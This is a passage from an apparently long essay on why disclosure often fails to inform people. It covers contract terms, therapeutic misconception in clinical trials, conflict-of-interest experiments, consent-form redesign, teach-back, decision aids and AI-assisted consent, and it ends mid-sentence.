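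The last harm is unfairness, because everyone pays for disclosures but educated and well-off people understand them better. Comcast's customer agreement required disputes to go to private arbitration unless the customer opted out within 30 days. Customers who found and understood this clause could opt out and keep the right to sue. Comcast would probably pass the cost of their lawsuits on to all its customers, including those who had missed the clause and could no longer sue.

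The evidence for these harms is uneven. Pechmann's experiment measured crowding out directly, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account of who subsidizes whom is mostly economic reasoning, and they don't estimate how much money is involved.

### Whether partial success is failure

Craswell agrees with about 85 percent of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say, but thinks they never explain what would count as success. They cite a study in which 90 percent of consumers misunderstood how annual percentage rates relate to quoted interest rates. One could also say that 10 percent understood, and ask whether helping them was worth the cost. Craswell could not find any study they cite that weighed a disclosure's total costs against its benefits and found that the costs were greater.

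The long chain of steps that disclosure depends on is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. Craswell counts nine steps in Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, from lawmakers identifying a problem to customers analyzing what they have read. If each step independently goes right 80 percent of the time, all nine go right about 13 percent of the time (0.8⁹). A disclosure that helps 13 percent of people could still be an excellent bargain if it is cheap and prevents an expensive mistake, though it would disappoint anyone who expected informed consumers. The payday lenders' envelopes cost almost nothing to print, so reducing borrowing by a tenth might easily justify them.

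Craswell therefore recommends weighing the number of people whose beliefs improve, and how much those beliefs matter, against the number whose beliefs get worse. An eight-point fall in the share of people with a false belief about a drug's fatal side effect would justify considerable confusion about something minor, but the same fall for a false belief about afternoon deliveries might not justify adding a line of small print.

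This seems like the right way to judge consumer policy, but it doesn't help much with consent. If a disclosure raises understanding from 10 to 20 percent, it may be a good use of public money, but 80 percent of customers still don't understand what they agreed to, and their agreement is no more of an authorization than it was before. *Disclosure as Distribution* (2013), another reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, adds that people differ in their ability to use information, so judging any disclosure involves deciding who deserves help and who should be responsible for their own mistakes.

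### Disclosure as a way to improve what sellers offer

A disclosure might also help people who never see it, by giving sellers a reason to improve their products. Craswell calls disclosures with this aim "dynamic" and those that only help people choose among existing products "static."

Craswell uses *s* for a product's true quality, such as its safety, and *r* for what a buyer believes it to be. A static disclosure works if it moves *r* closer to *s*. But a seller considering an improvement cares how much buyers' beliefs will change if the product gets better. This is ∂r/∂s, the change in *r* for a small change in *s*, and ideally it equals 1. If it is only 0.4, buyers notice two fifths of any improvement, and the seller has too little reason to make it.

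Buyers can be right about a product's quality and still fail this test. If everyone expects software licenses to be harsh, and they are, then *r* equals *s*. But a company that wrote a more lenient license would gain nothing unless somebody noticed.

Informing people about a risk can conflict with giving producers a reason to reduce it. Suppose every food package had to carry the same warning about sodium. More people might learn that sodium is dangerous, but fewer might notice which brands contain less of it, so producers would have less reason to cut it.

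### When a few readers protect everyone

A few buyers who read contract terms may be enough to protect the rest. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued that if enough buyers compare terms, and sellers can't tell them apart from everyone else, competition will force sellers to offer good terms to all. Lawyers call this the informed-minority argument and have often used it to oppose regulation. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned similarly in a 1996 software license case, writing that "[c]ompetition among vendors" protects consumers in a market economy.

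How many readers are enough? Bakos and colleagues set out a model that answers this, and a simple version of it goes as follows. Suppose that a seller makes a profit of *m* on each sale with bad terms, and that good terms would cost the seller an extra *k* per sale. A share α of buyers read the contract and refuse to buy if the terms are bad. Everyone else buys either way. For every potential buyer, the seller then earns *m* − *k* on average with good terms and (1 − α)*m* with bad ones. Good terms pay if

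*m* − *k* > (1 − α)*m*, which simplifies to α > *k*/*m*.

Bakos and colleagues estimated *k* from what software companies charged for a year of maintenance and support, one of the more valuable things a license can include. They put its cost at about 20 percent of the product's price. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to produce, so *m* is close to the full price, and about 20 percent of buyers would have to read the license. They found that about 0.1 percent did.

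In a market with 1,000 buyers and a $64 program (the median price in the sample), good terms would cost the seller $12,800, while bad terms would drive away one reader and lose $64. The estimate of *k* is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 200 to change the conclusion.

The formula also shows that a minority of readers could be enough only if the terms are cheap for the seller to improve or the profit on each sale is large. One reader per 1,000 might be enough to make a seller offer a term that costs it less than 0.1 percent of the price, such as a slightly fairer procedure for settling disputes. With smaller profits, more readers are needed. If a shop makes a profit of 25 percent of the price on each sale and better terms would cost it 20 percent, then 80 percent of its customers would have to read them.

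Readers must also be willing to refuse to buy when the terms are bad. In Marotta-Wurgler's data, people who read a software license were just as likely to buy when its terms were one-sided. If that holds generally, bad terms would not reduce sales no matter how many people read them, so readers would give sellers no reason to offer better ones.

The argument also holds only if the seller cannot treat customers who read the contract differently from those who don't. Comcast's opt-out clause let customers who read it escape arbitration without improving the contract for anyone else. A business can do the same informally by making exceptions for customers who complain. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that people who read contracts are unusual and may want different things from those who don't. The argument hardly applies in medicine, because one patient's careful reading does not change the risks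 of another patient's operation.

Customers might instead rely on experts who read the contracts for them. Bakos and colleagues checked whether the shoppers in their study had visited any of 25 popular websites likely to discuss software licenses. In 148,552 browsing sessions, they found three shoppers who had looked at information about a license. Bakos and colleagues say their results do not rule out that sellers behave well to protect their reputations, but a reputation can grow without mandated disclosure. People were more likely to open the licenses of small companies and of free software, which suggests that they trusted well-known sellers more.

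The argument is more plausible for prices than for fine print. Many people compare prices, so a seller who charges too much quickly loses customers.

### Simple ratings

A rating can make quality nearly as easy to compare as price. The usual example is Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began to require restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections. Diners can read the grade in a second, and restaurants know that their customers can see it. Bubb reports that Jin and Leslie (2003) found a 20 percent fall in foodborne illness. For years this was probably the best evidence that disclosure could improve a market.

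Later work has badly weakened the case that restaurant grades improve health. Daniel Ho (2012) studied grades in San Diego and New York City and found no health benefit. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. In New York, a restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted its score at later inspections. Bubb reasonably inferred that the cities had poor inspection systems, and asked what Los Angeles had done better.

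Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles may not have reduced illness at all. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the reported 20 percent drop with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began. Illness then fell in Los Angeles, but also in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may have had some effect, but the drop is no longer good evidence for it.

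Bubb gives salad dressing as a better example. Before 1990, makers of low-fat dressings usually printed the fat content on the bottle, while makers of high-fat dressings usually didn't. Customers could have guessed that an unlabeled dressing was fatty, but they couldn't tell how fatty. After Congress made nutrition labels compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that nutrition labels have been relatively successful, but note that tastes were changing anyway and that people who cut down on one fatty food tend to eat more of another.

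Ratings have a particular weakness in finance, because the customers who care most about a good rating may be the ones a firm least wants. In the 1980s the Federal Trade Commission considered using disclosure to address harsh debt-collection terms in consumer loans. Craswell suggests that it could even have scored each lender's contract. But a lender known for leniency would attract borrowers who expected to default, so the Commission doubted that lenders would compete to treat debtors well. It banned the worst practices instead, which protected borrowers whether or not they read their contracts.

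## When people mistake whose interests the expert serves

A consent form or a contract describes what a person is agreeing to, such as an operation's risks or a loan's cost. People can understand every fact on the form and still be wrong about what the other party is trying to achieve, and a longer list of risks won't correct that mistake.

Medical trials provide the best-studied example. In the early 1980s the psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth and their colleague Charles Lidz interviewed people who had joined psychiatric studies. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report of a 2021 lecture by Appelbaum, describes one of them, a 25-year-old college-educated woman whose trial compared two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She explained without prompting that participants would be randomly assigned to three groups. When the interviewer asked how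 the researchers would choose her own medication, she said she had no idea, and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She thought each person would probably get the drug they needed. She could define "random" and wondered aloud whether her own study worked that way, but decided that it didn't.

Appelbaum, Roth and Lidz (1982) gave the name "therapeutic misconception" to a trial participant's mistaken belief that researchers choose the procedures for his or her own medical benefit. This belief is natural because it is true of ordinary care. A doctor picks a drug to suit the patient, changes the dose if she does badly, and adds other drugs if she needs them. In a trial, a computer may pick the drug, the protocol may fix the dose and forbid other drugs, and neither the patient nor her doctor may know what she is taking. Researchers do this to get a reliable answer, which will mainly help future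 patients.

*Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes three forms of the mistake. Participants in a trial may think that researchers will tailor the treatment to them. They may not realize that the trial's main purpose is to advance knowledge. Or they may expect too much benefit because they misunderstand the trial's methods, for example if they don't know that half the participants are getting a placebo.

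### Wrong odds and hope

Someone can also understand what the researchers want and still overestimate the benefit of a trial. Horng and Grady called this therapeutic misestimation (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2023, *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*). In early-stage cancer trials run through a US National Cancer Institute program between 2000 and 2019, scans showed a favorable response in 12.2 percent of cases. A patient who knows that such a trial exists to find a safe dose, but puts her own chance of a response at 50 percent, has made a numerical mistake that her doctor can correct.

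Horng and Grady thought that how much a misestimation matters depends on how large the error is and what the person has to lose. Heynemann and colleagues give the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the risk that an experimental drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips. Horng and Grady thought that misconception always matters, though others dispute this.

Hoping to benefit from a trial is not a mistake, and many people join one because it might help them, while knowing that it probably won't.

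Experts have had trouble making these distinctions. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, report on a workshop where specialists discussed a question asking whether a study was meant to help only the patients enrolled, only future patients, or both. They all rejected the first answer but could not agree on which of the other two was right. The definition the paper proposes requires people to understand only that the defining purpose of research is to produce general knowledge. It leaves out overestimated benefit, because a person can expect too much benefit and still understand what research is for.

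Some doctors also confuse research with treatment, so it is hard to blame patients for doing the same. Henderson and colleagues cite a survey in which 20 percent of oncologists said that the main societal purpose of research was to ensure state-of-the-art therapy for the participants.

### How common the misconception is

Appelbaum's group reported in 1987 that 40 percent of 88 people in psychiatric studies expected researchers to assign treatments according to clinical need. Half thought the researchers would adjust their dose to suit them. Some researchers blamed this on the participants' psychiatric illnesses, but later studies found the same mistake in trials of all kinds.

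These studies relied on interviews, so the group built a questionnaire. For *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects* (2012), Appelbaum, Lidz and their collaborators recruited 220 participants from trials at four American medical centers and asked how much they agreed with 28 statements. They kept the ten that worked best, which gave a scale from 10 to 50. One of the statements is that the study's purpose is to give each person the best treatment available.

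Interviews used to check the scale showed signs of misconception in 101 of 200 people (50.5 percent). Thirty-five percent were wrong about benefit, for instance because they thought a researcher's most important task is to make sure the study helps the people in it. Another mistake, expecting individualized treatment, appeared in 24.5 percent, and 15 percent misunderstood the study's purpose. Some people made more than one of these mistakes.

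The scale is good enough for comparing the averages of two groups, but not for deciding whether a particular patient has understood. A randomly chosen person with the misconception will score higher than one without it about 68 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. At the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of error, the scale identified 72 percent of the people who had the misconception, but it also flagged 39 percent of those who didn't.

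### Whether the questions create the problem

Scott Kim, a psychiatrist who studies research ethics, has argued that experts often misinterpret what participants say. Relias Media's *Therapeutic misconception not well understood* describes a study that Kim led of a Parkinson's disease trial. Surgeons in the trial either transferred a gene into the patient's brain or, as a placebo, only drilled a hole in the skull. Kim's team asked people what a participant's chances were of ending up in each group, and 83 percent correctly answered 50 percent. Only 55 percent gave the right number when asked about their own chances. The rest made remarks instead, such as that they would be disappointed not to get "the real thing."

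That drop may not reflect the mistake Appelbaum's interviewee made, although it looks similar. The people who gave the right number made the same kinds of remarks, and participants went on to mention prayer, luck or positive thinking. Kim compares them to fans who know the odds but insist that their losing team could win on Saturday, in a conversation where nobody is asking for the odds.

Kim, Wilson and De Vries (2015), in *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?*, tested whether misread questions make the misconception look more common than it is. They had 100 laypeople read online about an early trial for the nerve disease ALS and answer a question about the purpose of the research, then ran a follow-up with 135 more. Many people thought the question was about their own reasons for joining. Among those who understood it as intended, only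 2.5 percent showed a misconception. Of those who seemed to have one, 91.4 percent had misread the question.

Surveys that rely on a question about purpose now look unreliable. The 2012 estimate is harder to dismiss because it came from interviews, where the interviewer can ask what someone means, and because misreading the purpose was the rarest of the three mistakes. Kim and colleagues' respondents also weren't deciding about treatment for themselves, and someone with ALS may have much stronger reasons to believe a trial is meant to help them. The true rate among real participants is probably well above 2.5 percent but could be well below half.

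Supporters of the concept have defended it on similar grounds. In MRCT Center's *Therapeutic Misconception Revisited* (2025), the summary of a research ethics meeting at Harvard, one speaker answered the charge that judgments of misconception are subjective by pointing to the 2012 scale. The speaker accepted, however, that the same belief can be right in one trial and wrong in another. High expectations of benefit may be accurate in a trial that compares two established treatments, but a misconception in the first test of a new drug.

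Appelbaum and Lidz (2006) also argued, in *Re-Evaluating the Therapeutic Misconception*, that the mistake matters even if trial participants do no worse medically than other patients. They were replying to an earlier critique. In the 2021 lecture, Appelbaum added the practical concern that many participants eventually learn they got a placebo, or that chance decided their treatment, and that some become angry enough to sue. At the MRCT Center meeting, someone described a patient who had joined a study hoping for a higher dose of a drug and felt deceived after learning about randomization.

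Wendler (2012), in *Time to stop worrying about the therapeutic misconception*, would drop the concept. What people should understand depends on their circumstances and on the study, so Wendler wants researchers to work that out instead of trying to measure and dispel a general misconception. This is sensible advice, but in many trials participants would need to understand that nobody will choose their treatment to suit them, so researchers would still have to dispel the misconception.

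### Explaining why trials are built as they are

Some people can define randomization but fail to apply it to themselves. Lidz and colleagues' explanation, which Christopher and colleagues adopt, is that people interpret information about a trial in terms of their own illness. A patient who learns that there are two groups naturally wonders which would be better for her. She fits each new fact into her understanding of her own treatment, so more facts add detail without changing her assumption that the trial is about her treatment.

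*Clinical features of Parkinson's disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception*, a large survey, offers some support for this. Patients' knowledge of clinical trials had essentially no correlation with misconception (0.015). But education does seem to help, since more educated people score lower on the misconception scale. They may be more used to thinking about research in general terms, or just be better at questionnaires.

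Researchers can also encourage this mistake. Appelbaum thinks they rarely or never deceive people deliberately, but they avoid the word "experiment" and give trials names like BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL. *Therapeutic misconceptions*, an article for surgical teams, warns that the mistake is more likely when the person asking for consent is also the patient's own doctor. A patient with a chronic disease may need that doctor for years and feel obliged to agree.

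Christopher and colleagues tried to change how people thought about clinical trials before giving them the details of one. They recruited patients with heart disease, cancer, diabetes, high blood pressure or depression, and 154 completed the study. Each considered an imaginary trial for their own disease, modeled on real trials. About half saw only a standard consent presentation. The others first watched a 12-minute narrated slideshow about why researchers design trials as they do.

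The slideshow first explained that the researchers were running the trial because they did not know whether the new treatment was better. It then explained that random assignment keeps the groups comparable and that the researcher cannot influence which treatment each patient gets. It gave similar reasons for limiting doses and other medication, and for keeping both patient and doctor from knowing which drug the patient was taking. Finally, it stated that all of these measures served to make the results valid, not to improve anyone's care.

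In the results table, patients who saw the slideshow averaged 24.9 on the ten-item scale, against 30.9 for the others. The abstract gives the first score as 26.4, which would reduce the difference from 6 points to 4.5, below the 5 points the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful. Their stated difference of 6 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 10, agrees with the table.

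More of the patients who saw the slideshow had college degrees (43 percent, against 31 percent), but the difference in scores remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for education. A bigger worry is that the patients answered the questionnaire right after a presentation that had more or less told them the answers. The woman in Appelbaum's interview could also recite the design of her trial. A better test would ask people some time later how they expected researchers to choose their own treatment.

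Some researchers had feared that correcting the misconception would sharply reduce enrollment in their trials. In this study, 52.4 percent of patients who saw the slideshow said they would join, against 56.3 percent of those who did not see it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to rule out a substantial drop. More reassuringly, people willing to join and people unwilling to join had almost the same misconception scores (27.9 and 27.8), which suggests that the misconception was not why people agreed. But the trial was imaginary, so patients risked nothing by agreeing to join.

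Christopher and colleagues called for a test in real trials, and nobody seems to have published one. The MRCT Center's 2025 summary still cites only the 2017 study as evidence for reframing. *The effect of animated consent material on participants' willingness to enrol* is a plan for a study that uses the same scale, but again with a hypothetical trial. *Interventions to support patient decision making about taking part in health research* (Hersch, O'Hara and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of tools for people deciding whether to join research. The tools generally increased knowledge and had little effect on how many people joined. The review excluded material that only conveys information, so it does not show whether the slideshow would work.

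### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Trial participants misunderstand an aim that researchers are usually willing to explain, but a broker who earns a commission or a doctor paid by a drug company may have an aim he would rather not mention. The usual legal remedy is to make him disclose it, in the hope that clients will trust his advice less and that embarrassment will lead him to give better advice.

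In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins. Students acting as clients saw each jar briefly and from a distance, then guessed how much money it held. They earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jars more closely and suggested an amount to each client. Some advisers earned more when their client guessed accurately. The rest earned more when their client guessed high, and the experimenters told only some of their clients about this incentive.

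Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24, so disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Clients who knew about the conflict marked the advice down more than clients who didn't, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses were less accurate and they earned less money, while their advisers earned more.

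If clients already discount biased advice too little, disclosure brings them closer to the truth only if it increases their discounting by more than it increases advisers' exaggeration. In this experiment, disclosure increased the exaggeration by about $4 and the discounting by less.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may have expected clients to discount their advice and raised it to compensate, and they may have felt that misleading a client was more acceptable once the client had been warned. Clients knew the direction of the bias but not its size, and people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it.

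Clients may also follow advice they have good reason to distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people chose between two prize draws, one clearly better than the other, after hearing from an adviser who would gain if they chose the worse one. Disclosing the conflict made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to take it. Turning it down now looked like accusing the adviser of dishonesty, and some people felt they should help him once they knew what he wanted. A patient whose surgeon mentions that he earns a fee for each operation could easily feel both pressures.

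The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. These changes affect how people decide and don't require them to know more about the conflict.

### When disclosure does less harm

The coin experiment involved strangers who met once, with no reputations to protect and no professional duties, and its advisers could not get rid of their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept one. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, and clients got better advice as a result. Disclosure may therefore work well for a doctor who can turn down a drug company's gifts and badly for a broker whose whole income is commission.

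*Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a duty to put clients first. Other experiments, including *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013), have found little effect either way. The perverse effect therefore occurs in some settings but not all.

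There is less evidence from actual patients. *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment at the Cleveland Clinic in which some patients received information about their doctors' industry ties before an appointment. These patients knew more about the ties, but there was no significant change in their trust in their doctors or in whether they kept their appointments. They may have reasonably judged the ties unimportant, or they may not have known what to do with the information.

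In later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. A second opinion can show a client roughly how large the bias is, which disclosing the adviser's conflict of interest cannot do alone.

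## Decision aids, teach-back and rewritten forms as ways to raise understanding

Ordinary consent procedures seem to inform people no better than they did in the 1980s, but researchers have found methods that do better when tested. The slideshow about research design tried to change how patients thought about trials. Most other methods have the simpler aim of conveying the facts or helping people compare their options.

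### Rewriting the form

The most obvious remedy for a long, difficult consent form is a shorter, simpler one. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a form from a real trial of a stroke-prevention drug. The long version was the original, which Bristol Myers Squibb had used in 30 countries. For the medium version, the researchers cut repetition, simplified the wording and put the risks in tables. The short version followed a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2024.

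The researchers randomly assigned 334 American adults one version to read online and asked them to imagine deciding whether to join the trial. Participants then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Estimated reading time (minutes) | 31.5 | 17.5 | 6 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
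| Average comprehension score (%) | 65.7 | 79.3 | 69.3 |
| Identified the drug's most common risk (%) | 31.1 | 68.2 | 57.3 |
| Understood randomization (%) | 57.3 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
| Felt well or very well informed (%) | 93.2 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| Felt they got all the information they wanted (%) | 85.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| Found the form too long (%) | 39.8 | 12.1 | 16.1 |

People who read the medium form got about two more questions right than people who read the long one. People who read the short form did not score significantly better than those who read the long one, although it was a fifth of the length. The short form was about as easy to read as the medium form, so its readers probably scored lower because of what it left out. More of them also wanted to know more about the study's procedures. We can't tell from the trial which change made the medium form better than the long one, because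 the researchers changed the length, wording and layout together.

About 95 percent of participants felt well informed, with no significant difference between the forms. More than two thirds of those who read the long form could not identify the drug's most common risk, yet 93 percent of them felt well informed. They were also slightly more likely than the others to say they had received all the information they wanted, though this could be chance. A hospital that relied on satisfaction surveys would have had little reason to replace the long form.

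Tănase and colleagues found a modest correlation between people's test scores and their ratings of their own understanding, which suggests that ratings may help identify which readers of a form understood it best. But the ratings did not show which form worked best in this trial. People presumably judge whether they followed what they read, and they can't easily notice what they missed.

The participants were not real patients, and nobody discussed the trial with them. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation with research staff might remove the differences between the forms. They also report that the medium form did not improve comprehension among less educated or minority participants, whom plain wording should have helped most. Only 36 readers of the medium form had no education beyond high school, so the study could easily have missed a benefit.

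*Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* reports that in two earlier trials, one of them START, people understood a simplified form no worse than a standard one, and in a third they understood it better. Even equal comprehension would be a good result if the simplified form took half as long to read.

Surgeons have tried replacing general consent forms with forms written for one operation. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice*, a systematic review, found five studies in which patients understood more with the specific form, but none had a low risk of bias. In one, patients received the specific form by post two weeks before surgery, while the comparison group saw only a general form on the day. The extra time may have helped as much as the form did.

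### Videos and quizzes

Adding a video to a consent form seems to do little to improve comprehension. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, researchers randomly assigned 1,535 people considering a study of obesity and heart disease to one of four versions of an online consent process. Everyone got an 11-page text, and three groups also got a video of about 13.5 minutes. One group's video was presented by a doctor, another's by an actor playing a patient, and the third's was an animation.

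In the text-only group, 87.3 percent got at least five of the seven questions right. The figures for the video groups were 85.9, 87.2 and 83.9 percent, none significantly different from the text-only group. The text-only group did so well that the videos had little room to help. The researchers tested only people who had agreed to join, so anyone who gave up because the text confused them would not appear in the results.

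Chan and colleagues likewise found no difference between a video and a written form, even on the question that required an inference.

Interactive tools have done better. Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, cite a systematic review in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved comprehension. In another trial, people understood a chemotherapy trial's procedures and risks better after a digital consent process with a video and a quiz than after a paper form. A quiz makes people use the information and shows them what they got wrong, whereas they can sit through a video without following it. Some of the benefit may just be practice for the researchers' test.

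### Teach-back

Teach-back means asking people to explain in their own words what they were told, and explaining it again until they can. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) instructs doctors and nurses to explain one small piece of information and then ask the patient to explain it back. To avoid sounding like an examiner, the doctor might say, "I want to make sure I explained things clearly." A good question is "When you get home, what will you tell your partner about this visit?" Asking "Do you understand?" is little use, because patients tend to say yes whether they do or not.

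If the patient gets something wrong, the doctor explains it differently and asks again. Suppose a surgeon says an operation relieves most people's pain but paralyzes about one in a hundred, and the patient replies that it will fix her back and is perfectly safe. The surgeon might ask her to picture 100 people having the operation, one of whom cannot walk afterward, and then ask what could happen to her. They repeat this until she can describe the risk correctly, then move on to the next point.

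A patient who repeats the doctor's exact words may not have understood them. Patients may look at a leaflet while answering, since the doctor is not testing their memory, but they should not read it aloud. For a practical task, such as measuring out a medicine, the doctor asks for a demonstration, because many people who can state the right dose still measure it incorrectly.

A doctor interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* described a misunderstanding that teach-back might have caught. The doctor had asked a patient with diabetes to add metformin to the drug he was already taking. The patient thought he was supposed to switch drugs, and neither of them discovered the mistake for three months.

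Most studies of teach-back report benefits. *Teach-back*, a 2020 systematic review, found favorable results in 95 percent of its studies, though most of those that measured learning did so immediately afterward. But this count gives weak studies as much weight as good ones. The best pooled evidence is probably a 2026 meta-analysis of randomized trials in adults by Vick and colleagues. It found no consistent effect on knowledge, according to *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026). Patients became more confident and better at following health advice, but the certainty of this evidence was low or very low.

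The results vary even among patients with heart disease and stroke. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes a heart failure trial in which patients who received teach-back still knew more 90 days later. In *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, stroke patients who received it felt they understood their medication better a week after leaving the hospital, but they did not know significantly more about their new medicines than other patients, either then or after three months.

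Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomized trials of teach-back with 1,299 participants, mostly parents and other caregivers of children. The clearest benefit was that caregivers made fewer mistakes when giving medicine. Most of the trials combined teach-back with other help, such as picture-based instructions or a better dosing syringe, so it is hard to know how much teach-back contributed. One trial isolated it by teaching 85 caregivers how much toothpaste to put on a child's brush, with or without teach-back. The amounts they used did not differ significantly between the two groups.

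The evidence on consent itself is more limited but more favorable. Koliou and colleagues cite a review that included three trials of consent discussions using teach-back or a test with feedback, and comprehension improved in all three. Teach-back also helps with individual patients in a way that average scores don't capture. A surgeon can learn from a wrong answer, but not from a signature, that this patient is not ready to agree, and can then delay the decision.

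### Decision aids

Consent forms usually describe something that a doctor or researcher has already proposed. A decision aid instead sets out the options, with their benefits and harms, and helps people clarify which outcomes matter to them. It may be a booklet, a video or a website.

A decision aid for someone with a badly worn knee, for example, might explain that there is a decision to make, and that surgery now, surgery later and treatment without surgery are all reasonable. It would then give the chances of pain relief and complications for each option, ideally as the number of people out of 100. Finally, it might ask the patient how important pain relief is to her compared with avoiding an operation or a long recovery. This last step would not belong on a form used only to get permission to operate.

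Decision aids have much better evidence than teach-back. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by the medical research network Cochrane, combined 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, including cancer screening and heart treatment.

People who used a decision aid scored an average of 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 13.2), or about one more correct answer on a ten-question test. This average doesn't show how many people understood the essential facts. Some of the improvement may also come from giving people any decent information at all, since some comparison groups received none.

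People with an aid were also 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately, meaning that they gave roughly the right chance of a benefit or harm. How many people get it right with an aid depends on how many would without one. If 10 in 100 would without an aid, about 19 would with one, and if 40 would without, about 78 would with one. People can also know a risk without taking it into account.

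The most important result for consent is that people with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. A choice generally counts only if the person knows the main facts and chooses the option that fits what they say matters to them. This measure comes closer to Faden and Beauchamp's autonomous authorization than a knowledge score does, because it excludes people who know the facts but go along with a treatment they don't want.

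The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence for this result as moderate, compared with high for the results on knowledge and risk. It came from only 21 of the trials. Values are also hard to measure, and an aid that helps people work out their values may influence the answers that researchers later compare with their choices. The result doesn't show that anyone's health improved.

In these trials, people with a decision aid both knew more and felt better informed than people without one. They scored about 10 points lower out of 100 on a scale of feeling uninformed and about 8 points lower on a scale of being unclear about their values. They were also 28 percent less likely to leave the decision to the doctor, which is an improvement only for people who want to decide for themselves.

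Decision aids did not change how much people regretted their decisions. This may be because people judge a decision partly by how it turns out, and a well-informed patient can still have a bad result.

### AI-assisted consent

AI systems could in principle combine several of these methods by rewriting a form, answering questions about it and checking what the patient has understood. Most research so far has examined the text these systems produce. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies. In 18, an AI system answered common questions from patients, and in 10 it wrote or rewrote consent documents. Only five studied AI as part of the consent process itself.

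Studies of documents typically measure readability with a formula that uses word and sentence length to estimate the school grade a reader needs. Koliou and colleagues report that when GPT-4 simplified consent forms used at 15 teaching hospitals, the typical form went from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. They also point out that none of the document studies they reviewed showed that patients understood more. In a Korean study of forms for liver surgery, AI editing made the text easier to read, but reviewers rated its descriptions of the risks lower. Emanuel and colleagues' short form had the best readability score of the three but did no better than the original.

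Other studies asked patients for their opinions. In a German study of radiation treatment, 94 percent of patients found GPT-4's answers easy to understand, although the readability formula rated them very difficult. The formula may have been too strict, or the patients may have understood less than they thought. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which more than 80 percent of participants said GPT-4's summaries of cancer-trial consent forms had improved their understanding, but this improvement was also self-reported.

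Few randomized trials have tested AI systems with real patients, and they measured different outcomes. Aydin and colleagues (2023) compared patients who could ask GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, with patients who received the usual explanation from a physician. The AI group understood the risks significantly better and was about equally satisfied.

Chung and colleagues (2024) had men talk to ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation. Doctors rated these men's understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for men who had only the usual consultation, and the ChatGPT group's consultations were about three minutes shorter. The ratings are weaker evidence because the doctors gave their impressions instead of testing the patients. In a third trial, by Gan and colleagues (2025), patients having a knee replaced were less anxious and more satisfied after AI-assisted consent,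 but neither result shows that they understood more. Dababneh and colleagues say that understanding improved in a fourth trial but do not give its results.

Koliou and colleagues say that direct evidence on AI-assisted surgical consent is limited to simulations and studies of documents. This slightly understates the evidence, since the vasectomy and knee trials involved real surgical patients. However, only the angiography trial clearly reported better comprehension.

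Satisfaction can also depend on who people think is talking to them. Koliou and colleagues describe a British experiment in which participants judged a consent conversation attributed to an AI system, a junior doctor or a surgeon. Only 59.5 percent were satisfied when the conversation was attributed to AI, compared with more than 93 percent when the same conversation was attributed to a human. A satisfaction survey might therefore underrate an AI system that explains things well.

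Several studies found errors in what AI systems told patients:
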